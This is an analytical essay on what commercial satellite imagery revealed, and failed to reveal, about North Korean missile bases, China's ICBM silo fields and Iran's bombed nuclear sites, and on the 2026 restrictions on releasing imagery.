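President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018, but by November talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons had stalled. On November 12, CSIS's Beyond Parallel project published two reports by Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins, who had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. One described a base called Sakkanmol, 85 kilometers north of the demilitarized zone. The newspaper coverage was much more controversial than the facts about the bases.

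Much of the new information in CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* came from sorting through earlier claims. Press reports and defectors had placed missile bases in more than 65 locations. According to the report, some of these were the same base under different names or spellings, others were bases for anti-aircraft missiles or rocket launchers, and some sources had merely repeated one another. Removing these errors left about 15 to 20 real missile bases.

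At Sakkanmol they mapped seven tunnel entrances, each 6 to 7 meters wide and protected by a high bank of rock and earth. They also found a drive-through shelter where crews could fuel and arm missiles. They judged from the size of the entrances that the tunnels could hold short-range Scud missiles or the longer-range Rodong. Besides the images, Bermudez, who had been studying these bases since 1985, drew on interviews with defectors and officials, which readers could not check.

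The base was already publicly known. CSIS itself cited 1999 press reports about Sakkanmol. South Korea's military had identified it as the launch site of a missile in March 2016, according to The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea*.

The New York Times presented the findings very differently. *In North Korea Missile Bases Suggest a Great Deception* (Sanger and Broad, 2018) said that North Korea was "moving ahead with its ballistic missile program at 16 hidden bases." According to the article, the deception was that North Korea had offered to dismantle one major launch site while continuing to improve more than a dozen others. The article's opening sentence did say that American intelligence agencies had long known about the network.

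The reports gave little support for "moving ahead." Leon Sigal, a former member of the newspaper's editorial board, pointed out in 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) that CSIS had seen only minor changes at Sakkanmol since Kim came to power in December 2011. The overview report mentioned significant construction at some other bases after Kim reorganized the missile force, but it did not say that North Korea had done this work since the Singapore meeting.

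The published images of Sakkanmol were all taken on March 29, 2018, so they could not have shown work done after the June 12 meeting. The Nation called the claim of progress since then "laughable" for this reason, which goes a little too far. CSIS also wrote that the base was active and reasonably well maintained as of November, so it presumably had later information. But it did not publish a later image, and maintaining a base is not the same as expanding it.

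Calling this a "deception" was a larger mistake, and one that satellite images could not have corrected. Operating the bases would have deceived the United States only if North Korea had promised to close or disclose them, and it had not. In Singapore, Kim had agreed to "work toward complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula, but CNN (2018) noted that the statement did not cover missiles. In his New Year's address, he had publicly called for mass production of missiles and warheads. *Newly revealed North Korean missile bases cast doubt on value of Trump’s summit* (Taylor, 2018), in the Washington Post, quoted Lewis as saying that "Kim hasn't broken any promises."

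The State Department added to the confusion by listing the elimination of ballistic missile programs among Kim's commitments. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korean Missile Bases are a Violation, but Not a "Deception"* includes that statement and draws a useful distinction. The bases violated United Nations resolutions requiring North Korea to give up its missile programs, but North Korea had not hidden a breach of any deal with Trump, because there was no such deal.

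### The authors' defense

Bermudez told the Korea Times that he and his colleagues had not meant to make a political point with the word "undeclared," which in arms control describes a site that has not been formally listed under an agreement. He said they had used the word "in a general sense," and that people should read it without thinking of the negotiations then under way (Jung, 2018, *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*).

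The overview report said that a final nuclear deal would presumably have to require that the missile bases be declared, verified and dismantled. The Sakkanmol report said that the partial dismantling of the much-publicized Sohae launch site "obscures the military threat" from the others. Cha, who had worked on Asia policy in George W. Bush's White House, told the Times that people were worried Trump would accept a bad deal. The authors had good reason to say that a deal should cover missiles, but because they had written about the negotiations, they could have expected a journalist to do so too.

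Cha's own defense was more consistent. He said the bases showed a missile program "beyond what the North Koreans have put on the table for negotiation," and that CSIS wanted any agreement to meet high standards. In a February 2019 report on another base, CSIS responded to the objection that North Korea had no duty to declare the bases by listing ten Security Council resolutions that banned the country from developing and testing ballistic missiles. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the bases were legitimate, but it did not show that Kim had deceived anyone.

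The Times also defended its story as "based on satellite imagery analyzed by experts," but the critics were not disputing the images. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, called the CSIS report "excellent" while rejecting the newspaper's account of it. He wrote that Kim would be a fool to give up his missiles before getting a deal.

Joshua Pollack, who worked with Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned that the coverage put the credibility of open-source research on North Korea at risk, according to the summary in the center's *Joshua Pollack’s Articles*. He had reason to worry, because many more people see a headline than read the report behind it, and those who find out that the headline was wrong may blame the analysts.

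Trump dismissed the story as "Fake News." In a tweet quoted in The Hill's *Trump* (2018), he wrote that the government knew about the sites and that nothing unusual was happening there. On both points he was closer to the CSIS report than the newspaper was. South Korea's government, which wanted the talks to succeed, said the report contained "nothing new," and an official warned that words like "undeclared" and "deception" could block negotiations. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, instead said Trump should not meet Kim again until North Korea took concrete steps to roll back its weapons.

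Researchers have tested experimentally how disclosures like this one affect public opinion. The November 2018 disclosure did not stop the diplomacy, and Trump and Kim met again three months later.

### Sohae after Hanoi

North Korea has launched satellites and tested large rocket engines at Sohae, on its northwest coast. Workers began dismantling parts of the site in the summer of 2018 and then stopped. That September, according to Aju Daily's *S. Korea urges cautious attitude in handling missile information*, Kim promised South Korea that he would permanently dismantle the site's launch and engine-test facilities with international inspectors present.

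Kim's second summit with Trump, in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019, ended without an agreement. On March 5, both 38 North and CSIS published images from March 2 that showed workers rebuilding structures at the launch pad and the engine test stand. The rebuilding looked like Kim's response to the summit because the images appeared within a week of it. CSIS suggested that it might be a show of resolve after the United States refused to lift sanctions.

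The images did not establish that order of events. 38 North compared them with an earlier picture and could say only that the rebuilding had begun between February 16 and March 2. That period started eleven days before the summit opened and ended two days after it closed. Two days is not long to bring in cranes and put up walls and a roof, so the work had probably started before the talks failed. North Korea might have been preparing for failure, trying to gain something to trade away, or repairing a site it still wanted to use. An image from a day or two before the summit might have shown that the rebuilding was not a response to the summit's failure, but it could not have shown which of these other motives was behind it.

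South Korea's intelligence service, which had its own information, told lawmakers on March 5 that North Korea was restoring part of the site, including a roof and a door. The next day Trump said that he would be very disappointed in Kim if the reports were true, but stressed that they were early. 38 North soon reported that Sohae appeared to be back in normal working order, and many people speculated that Kim would launch a rocket. North Korea launched no satellite in 2019, but that December it used the site for two tests, which outside experts thought were of rocket engines.

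## China's missile silo fields, 2021

In the summer of 2021, outside analysts found three fields of missile silos in the deserts of northern China by searching for them. Analysts had found Natanz and Al Kibar only after learning roughly where to look from a tip or a leak. Together, the three fields have room for about 320 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from China. Until then, China had operated about 20 ICBM silos.

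The analysts had reason to look for new silos. Since 2018 the Pentagon had said in its annual reports on China's military that China appeared to be considering silos for its newest ICBM, the DF-41. In the spring of 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that China was well ahead of the pace needed to double its nuclear stockpile within the decade. Jeffrey Lewis and Hans Kristensen each began looking after that warning. But nobody had publicly named a location, and China covers more than nine million square kilometers.

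### A training site as the template

Kristensen already knew what a new Chinese silo looked like during construction. According to Korda, he had started from a short video of an exercise on Chinese state television and located a missile training area that outsiders had not identified before. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* reported at least 16 silos under construction at the site, which is near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia.

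The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes work on one of these silos in 2019. By early August, the builders had dug a deep hole 6 meters wide inside a shallower one about 15 meters across. The next month they put a shelter over it, which they removed when the silo was complete. The first four silos had solid sheds, but in early 2021 the builders switched to inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The shelters hid the silos from satellites. They also protected the work from desert sandstorms and from winter temperatures below −25°C, which can freeze and crack concrete.

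The domes made the silos much easier to find. In an image with 3-meter resolution, a 6-meter hole is only two pixels wide and hard to identify. The most common type of dome covers about 4,100 square meters, or more than 450 pixels.

### Yumen, Hami and Ordos

Decker Eveleth, a college student who had earlier mapped China's missile brigades with Lewis and David La Boon, found the first field in June 2021 near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis said that Eveleth had "devised a clever search strategy" and that there were many more silos than either of them expected, according to Middlebury. The Washington Post published the discovery on June 30. Its story, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos*, reported 119 sites.

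In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth put the number of silos at 120, spread over about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometers). Each shelter stood about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Images taken before some of the shelters went up showed round pits. Trenches, presumably for communication cables, ran from each of several possible launch control centers to ten silos.

A sharp satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so an analyst would have needed at least 24 to see the whole field once. The analyst would also have had no reason to order images of empty desert. Planet's near-daily 3-meter images already covered the area and were good enough to find the domes. Lewis and Eveleth then worked with the company to get sharper images of the important sites.

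The analysts first said that construction began after February 2021. When they checked older images more closely, they found that it had begun in March 2020. They had overlooked the early work, possibly because the first 11 shelters at Yumen were solid sheds, which are easy to miss when searching for domes.

Korda used the domes to find a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen. The New York Times reported the discovery on July 26 in *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*. Construction at Hami was less advanced than at Yumen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, domes stood at 14 sites and workers had cleared the ground for 19 more. Korda and Kristensen estimated from the outline of the grid that the field might eventually have about 110 silos, so less than a third of the planned sites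 were visible when they published. Later counts of about 320 silos across all three fields are consistent with their estimate.

The third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, became public on August 12. Rod Lee, who discovered it, worked for a US Air Force research institute, so the find was not strictly nongovernmental. But he used free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose sharpest pixels are 10 meters wide. Alert 5's *China building third ICBM silo site in Inner Mongolia* gives his count as 29 sites, 13 of them with domes. The domes were round this time and nearly 80 meters across, or about eight pixels. Lee noted in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* that no known missile unit was based nearby, which counted against his reading. He still judged the site "likely" to be a silo field because the spacing, digging and shelters closely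 resembled those at the other fields.

The three fields also have similar terrain. *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* (Faust, 2022) found that all three were on bare ground or scrub, with slopes under 1.5 degrees, and within 81 kilometers of a railway. Faust searched the rest of China for similar ground with bedrock at least 25 meters down, deep enough for builders to sink a DF-41 silo quickly, and chose eight candidate sites for future fields. A computer can apply such rules to a whole country, and analysts could automate the search for data centers with similar rules. But Faust took his limits for slope and distance from the three known fields, so those fields were bound to pass his test. His railway rule also excluded a large part of southwestern China that he thought was otherwise suitable. The Pentagon's December 2025 report still refers to only three fields.

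Jilantai may provide another template. In July 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* described a shallower launcher there that might hold several shorter-range missiles, though the images were inconclusive.

### Silos or wind turbines

The Global Times, a Chinese state-owned tabloid, reported that some people in China thought the supposed silos might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. This was reasonable to check, because Gansu has some of the world's largest wind farms, and turbines also stand in regular patterns on flat, open ground, with cables between them.

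The Federation of American Scientists found a site near the Ordos field with a similar but much tighter pattern. Sharper images showed that the structures there were small, looked nothing like the domes or silos, and were for wind turbines. An analyst relying on the pattern alone could have wrongly reported it as a silo field.

The domes were better evidence than the pattern. Those at Yumen and Hami were identical to the ones at Jilantai, where images had shown curved sections of silo wall, and the Federation knew of no other group of inflatable domes on this scale in China. The best evidence came when the builders removed the domes, more than 40 of them by late 2021, including at least 29 at Yumen. Images then showed what looked like silo hatches, which turbine foundations don't need, on raised mounds of earth. Beside them were small service buildings and access roads with turns wide enough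 for missile trucks. One image of Jilantai appeared to show a crew loading a missile.

Wind turbines may eventually be built among the silos at Yumen, but that would not make the site a wind farm, since some American missile silos also have turbines nearby.

Even after this, the Federation continued to call the silos "suspected" or "probable" and warned against confirmation bias. The caution was justified because all three identifications relied on analysts' reading of Jilantai, so a mistake about that site would have been repeated in all three.

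Strategic Command soon "all but confirmed" the finds on Twitter, the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg wrote in Good Authority that August. The command was not neutral, because it wanted support for new American weapons, but it also had spy satellites and other secret sources. China's government has barely acknowledged the fields but has not denied building them, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

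### How many silos hold missiles

The images showed that China was building silos. They did not show how many missiles or warheads would go into them. In July 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China's ICBMs could carry about 185 warheads, and worked out what the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami might add if China filled them all:

- one warhead per missile: 185 + 230 = 415
- three warheads per missile: 185 + 690 = 875

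The higher figure was based on the assumption that the silos would hold DF-41s. Korda and Kristensen presented both totals as possibilities and stressed that nobody outside China knew how it would use the silos.

Lewis thought many of the silos might stay empty. Their 3-kilometer spacing reminded him of an American plan from the late 1970s to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union could not know which ones to attack. A similar "shell game" would explain why China was building so many silos even though they are easy to find and vulnerable to accurate missiles. Eveleth, who had found the field, was neutral. Lewis and Eveleth also cited an account of how China had studied the American plan in the 1980s and then decided to build fake silos.

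The Pentagon wrote in its 2024 report that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. In December 2025 it put the number at "more than 100" and identified the missiles as DF-31 class. The Federation credits the DF-31 with one warhead, so the higher of its two scenarios now looks much less likely. If about a third of the silos are full, China may still be filling the rest, or it may be playing a milder version of Lewis's shell game.

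In *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) wrote that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to support the Pentagon's figure. He suggested that the figure might come from spies or intercepted messages. A closed hatch looks the same whether or not there is a missile under it, and a satellite can photograph a missile being loaded only if it passes over at the right time. Images from 2023 and 2024 showed more work than usual at several silos, but Kristensen and colleagues think China may have been repairing them after a corruption investigation rather than loading missiles. The Pentagon has reported that some silo lids did not work properly.

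Estimates of China's warheads depend on the same unknown. The Federation's current figure is about 620, close to the Pentagon's. But Kristensen and colleagues say they can get above 600 from public information and observable forces only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Their total therefore doesn't independently support the Pentagon's. They also warn that governments and outside groups often build on each other's estimates without readers knowing it.

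The Pentagon projected in 2021 that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030. This is more plausible than the 2011 tunnel estimate, because China is thought to have enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about that many. But China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, according to the SIPRI estimate in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. It would need to add 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also projected in 2022 that China might have 1,500 by 2035, but it has not repeated that figure.

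China's reasons for building the silos are harder still to infer from images. In 2021 the Federation listed nine possible motives, including surviving a first strike, getting past American missile defenses, and prestige. In WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021), Kristensen noted that the fields are too far inland for conventional cruise missiles from American ships to reach. This suggests China wanted the silos to survive an attack, but a country planning for almost any kind of nuclear war would want that too.

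Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the American stockpile, though American officials have said that China seeks to match the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size of China's force has followed its leaders' judgments about the country's main adversary, and that the buildup need not be a rush to parity.

### Use in Washington

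In August 2021 the commander of Strategic Command encouraged people to keep looking for silos, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg thought the command had probably known about the fields long before, and suggested it might have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher China policy. Once outsiders had published the images, the command could confirm them without revealing how much its own satellites could see.

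The silos soon became part of the argument for more American weapons. In January 2023 Strategic Command notified Congress that China had more ICBM launchers than the United States. That count included silos, many of which were still empty, and the United States still had more missiles and warheads. Senior Republicans on the armed services committees responded that the United States would need more weapons, including new kinds.

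Supporters of a larger arsenal also argue that American intelligence keeps underestimating China. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command after Richard, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." Their argument is fair for recent years, but earlier projections were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

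It is hard to say how much of this followed from the commercial images. Richard was already warning Congress before Eveleth found anything, and officials had their own secret evidence. The images mainly gave members of Congress and the public something they could see and discuss.

Chinese media and officials have argued that such reports feed an arms race. In 2021 the Global Times complained that American media and institutes were hyping the silos to give "more reason for the US to upgrade its nuclear arsenal," and warned that more American pressure would make China build faster. In December 2025, when reporters asked about the Pentagon's claim of more than 100 loaded silos, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of creating a "pretext" for such an upgrade, according to The Edge Singapore.

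In 2021 the Federation wrote that it, too, feared other nuclear powers would plan for the worst case, and that building more weapons in response could cause China to build even more. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg also thought that published images could stir up public opinion and push leaders toward confrontation.

Work at Yumen began more than a year before anyone published the images, so the images did not start the buildup. If the analysts had kept quiet, Strategic Command would probably have given Congress much the same warnings, and outsiders would have had less evidence to question them. Because the images were public, critics could point out that counting silos is not the same as counting warheads. Korda adds that outside estimates help diplomats, who can discuss them with other governments without revealing secrets.

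The Federation had hoped for arms control talks and suggested that the United States offer to limit its missile defenses in return for limits on Chinese forces, but little has come of this. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted a limit on its warheads. Before a planned meeting of the three countries' leaders in Shenzhen that November, a senior American official said that no deal was expected.

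## Iran, 2025 and 2026: bombed sites and withheld images

When outside analysts counted China's silos, American companies sold them new pictures of the desert within hours or days. Analysts still had that access in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The images soon showed craters, collapsed buildings and blocked tunnels, but not where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. IAEA inspectors could have checked, but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and within five weeks Planet Labs, the main supplier of daily pictures, had stopped releasing new pictures of Iran.

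### Trucks, tunnels and roofs

Israel began attacking Iran on June 13, 2025. On June 22 the United States hit three sites: the enrichment plant at Natanz; Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom; and Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and kept part of its stock in tunnels. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is close to weapon grade, and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

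A Maxar satellite image from June 19 showed 16 cargo trucks on the road to Fordow's tunnels. By the next day, according to Maxar, most of the trucks had moved about a kilometer away and bulldozers stood near the entrance. Some people concluded that Iran had driven the uranium away. President Trump wrote on social media that the vehicles belonged to concrete workers covering the shafts and that nothing had left the site. Later images showed earth blocking the tunnel entrances, which was consistent with his first claim. No image could support the second, because two pictures taken a day apart don't show what happened in between or what was inside the trucks.

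The uranium also takes up little room. In the chemical form that centrifuges use, it would weigh about 650 kilograms and, as a solid, fill less than a fifth of a cubic meter, not counting the containers. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the containers would fit in the trunks of about ten cars. Iran would not have needed 16 trucks to move it, and could have used vehicles that nobody would have noticed in an image.

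At Isfahan, damage to the tunnel entrances helps analysts check whether uranium has been removed. RFE/RL's *New Satellite Images Show Damage And Clean Up At Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) pairs Maxar images of the entrances from June 20 and June 22, and the second shows damage from the American attack. BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* (2025) reported further damage near the entrances. Vehicles can't leave through a blocked tunnel until someone digs it out, and the digging leaves visible marks. In March 2026 Grossi said that almost half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent had been in the Isfahan tunnels and was probably still there, partly because satellite images showed no sign of removal.

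His reasoning doesn't apply to anything Iran moved before the strikes, and it works only if someone takes pictures often. RFE/RL showed that workers at Natanz had covered a bomb crater with dirt within two days of the attack, so an analyst with one picture a week could have missed it. Opening a tunnel, taking out some containers and closing it again would take longer than covering a crater, but not necessarily months.

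Images also could not show the damage inside the plants. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. A leaked American intelligence assessment cast doubt on his claim, as the BBC noted, and the White House rejected the assessment. The holes in the ridge above Fordow showed where the bombs had gone in, but not what had happened to the centrifuges. Grossi expected very heavy damage, but he based this on the size of the bombs and centrifuges' sensitivity to vibration.

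Iran also kept digging at a mountain just south of the Natanz plant, often called Pickaxe Mountain. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly workshop in 2020, Iran had announced that it would build another one underground in the area. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that work had picked up since the strikes, with a stronger tunnel entrance and a longer security wall. Analysts estimated that the halls were 80 to 100 meters down. They can estimate the volume of the halls very roughly from the heap of excavated rock, but they can't tell from it whether the halls are for assembling centrifuges or running them. Grossi said that Iran had refused to tell him what the tunnels were for.

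By late January 2026 Iran had put new roofs over two damaged buildings, one at Natanz and one at Isfahan, according to the Associated Press. Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images* (2026) reproduces a Planet image of the Isfahan roof from February 1. Iran may have wanted to search the rubble unseen for anything worth saving, or it may have begun to rebuild. Covered buildings at Parchin had raised much the same question in 2012, and someone had to go inside to look for an answer there too.

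### Planet's restrictions

On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' elementary school in Minab. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), journalists used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk had probably hit the school. The Pentagon disputed this at first. On March 2, CNN published an image of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where six American service members had died in a strike. The Pentagon had not yet given any details of that strike. Many of these early pictures came from Planet, according to *Blind Spots* (2026) in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

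On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. The delay did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether the American government had asked for it (Al-Monitor). The following week the company extended the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. It said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians (Al-Monitor).

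On April 4, Planet made the delay indefinite. It told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region, and that Planet would do so until the conflict ended. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, by Shakil (2026), reports that the hold covered everything since March 9, except images Planet chose to release for urgent needs or in the public interest. Images from March 9 had been due out on March 23 under the fourteen-day rule, so the new policy also covered images whose original delay had already ended.

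The indefinite hold on Iran lasted about three months. In early July, Planet released about 250,000 images of some 800 places in Iran, taken between early March and the end of June, according to Yonhap's *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Restrictions stayed in place for most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

Some news outlets overstated the release. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced that Planet had restored its "Middle East imagery pipelines." Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported destruction "across nearly 800 military sites," but 800 was the number of places in the images. The BBC had focused on two areas, Isfahan and Bushehr. Janes, a private intelligence company, estimates that Iran has 197 military bases.

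Analysts can now use the released images to check whether anyone opened a tunnel at a known site in April. But they could not have used Planet's images to warn a government in April, when it could still have acted. If the release covers only those 800 places, it is also little help in finding undiscovered sites.

In October, the satellite image dealer Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* (2026) that the blocked zones had shrunk significantly. Some remained in early December. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that companies were still limiting access to images of the Middle East at the American government's request.

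### Vantor's account and the security argument

Planet had said that the government asked every provider. But Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor said that for years it had reserved the right to limit who could order or buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating, or that adversaries were attacking. It was already applying such limits in parts of the Middle East. That may explain the conflicting accounts, since the government had little reason to ask Vantor for something it was already doing. Or Planet may have been wrong about the other companies.

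Vantor's policy made it harder to see both sides' losses. Early in the war, the company gave the press some sharp images, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. In a March blog post, it claimed that its images showed rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites, and an executive wrote that when images are widely available, "it becomes much harder to obscure what is actually happening." Within days, according to CJR, Vantor's occasional releases of images from the Gulf stopped as well. Such a selection can mislead readers about how a war is going even if every image is genuine.

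Some delay had a real security reason. Iran was firing at American bases, and Planet's customers could normally get an image a few hours after the satellite took it. An image that recent might show where aircraft were parked or whether the last missile had hit. Rudich (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, writes that data from foreign satellites had reportedly helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf.

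This supports the claim that images help with targeting, but it also suggests that Iran could get them elsewhere. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. American restrictions could still have made Iran's targeting slower or less certain, but they could not have cut off its access to satellite images.

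Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted a delay but not an indefinite one. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. He guessed that the government was embarrassed by what the images revealed. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said in Space.com's *It probably will start a precedent* (2026) that the hold seemed to affect what Americans could understand rather than what happened on the battlefield.

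Neither had direct evidence of the government's motive, and the officials CJR contacted declined to comment or did not reply. But Lair's point about the two weeks holds regardless of the motive, because aircraft and trucks will usually have moved by then and buildings already appear in older images. Withholding images for longer could otherwise keep Iran from learning which of its missiles had hit, but Iran had its own satellite images to check.

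Iran published images of more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. Washington Post reporters checked them against older Planet images and coarser European ones, and concluded they appeared genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. They found ten of these structures in older Planet images rather than in the images Iran had released. Because of the restriction, which was meant to limit what Iran could see, American journalists depended partly on images that Iran had chosen to publish.

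Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the loss of images mattered most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still disagree about what happened. Even the first delay, of four days, would have covered that period. The public therefore lost useful information at every stage, but only the short delays had a clear military benefit.

### Shutter control and voluntary requests

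The government did all this without using shutter control, its power under American satellite companies' licenses to order them to withhold images. According to CJR, it has never formally used that power. Such an order would be hard to challenge as a violation of press freedom because it would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper.

In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could take sharp images of the country. A purchase required no finding that national security was at risk, and because Ikonos had no competitor, one contract was enough.

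By 2020 there were many competitors, including foreign ones, and the government rewrote the licensing rules. It acknowledged that foreign satellites could supply much of the same data and that restricting American companies alone would therefore often achieve little. It narrowed its power to restrict them and promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary."

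That standard applies to government orders, but Planet had agreed to a request. The government therefore did not have to show that the area was as small as possible or set an end date, and Planet had no order to contest. If the government had issued an order, an indefinite hold on images of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones would have been difficult to justify.

Planet could have refused, but at some risk to its business. Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher, explained in a New York Times opinion video that the American government is the biggest customer of satellite imagery companies (Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). Rudich reports that American defense and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 percent of revenue at some companies. Defense and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's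 business and grew by more than 50 percent last year.

Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called such limits "business as usual" and told CJR that the only difference now was that the public knew. Planet and Maxar had delayed or limited images of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to restrict images of its territory. But the size of the area covered this time and the length of the hold were also new.

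The restrictions also covered places far from the fighting. Rudich lists Edwards Air Force Base in California, along with Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. Apollo Mapping told its clients of blocked zones in Europe and North America. Many of the data centers that AI analysts watch are on those two continents.

Congress may make the government's control more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, according to NEWSru.co.il. Supporters want tighter control over what companies sell worldwide. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily supply images of the same places.

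### What analysts used instead

The easiest replacement was Copernicus, the European program whose Sentinel satellites provide free images. The New York Times used it to show how Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used it to find a suspected oil spill near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. At Sentinel-2's 10-meter resolution, a cargo truck is about one pixel long and a quarter of a pixel wide, so the trucks at Fordow would have been a few faint specks at most. Analysts might still notice a large new roof, but they wouldn't be able to see what workers were carrying under it.

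The investigative group Bellingcat ran radar data from Sentinel-1 through a tool that marks damaged buildings across Iran and the Gulf. The tool is good for finding areas where many buildings have collapsed, but an analyst cannot tell from a change in the radar signal what a building was for.

Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) describes a newsletter in which Joseph Clark of The Economist wrote that careful analysis of Copernicus data can sometimes reveal as much as sharp commercial images. But he added that analysts could not have used the data to document the massacre at Al Fashir in Sudan or count people waiting for food aid in Gaza, because people would not have been visible in it.

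For sharp images, some newsrooms went to Airbus in France, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, or to dealers that sell images from other European, Asian and South American satellites. These sources can replace Planet for showing one building on one day, but they are a poor substitute for a daily record. At $200 an image, daily images of one site from March 9 to July 3 would have cost more than $23,000, assuming a satellite was available and the sky was clear. Buyers also have to know where to look. Airbus would not tell CJR its own policy on images of the region.

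Combining sources gave useful but incomplete results. BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* (2026) used older Planet images and images from providers outside the United States to document damage at 51 sites, about a quarter of the bases Janes thinks Iran has. The BBC called its count partial. To investigate strikes on Tehran's oil depots, the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues used weather satellite data and geolocated videos to model the smoke. That method would not work on a sealed tunnel at Isfahan, which gives off no smoke.

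Access to Europe's free satellite images also depended on politics. In July Copernicus delayed images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours at American request. Images of other areas were delayed too, although Internazionale called this an isolated case. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that Bellingcat compared when the Sentinel satellites took images with when users could get them, and found delays of about a day since late March for Gaza, Israel, part of the West Bank and the eastern Mediterranean. On November 5 the European Commission confirmed that it restricted some images but would not say where. A day's delay matters little for monitoring a tunnel that takes months to dig, but analysts got no notice of the delays and had to discover them themselves.

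Fake images are another risk when genuine ones are hard to get. Google withdrew an AI image tool from Google Earth after critics pointed out how easily people could misuse it. Henk van Ess, an expert on open sources, had used it to make fake satellite images, including of a nuclear power plant in Iran, and the tool never blocked his requests. Analysts can usually check a suspicious image against another company's image of the same place and date, but during a blackout a second image may not be available.

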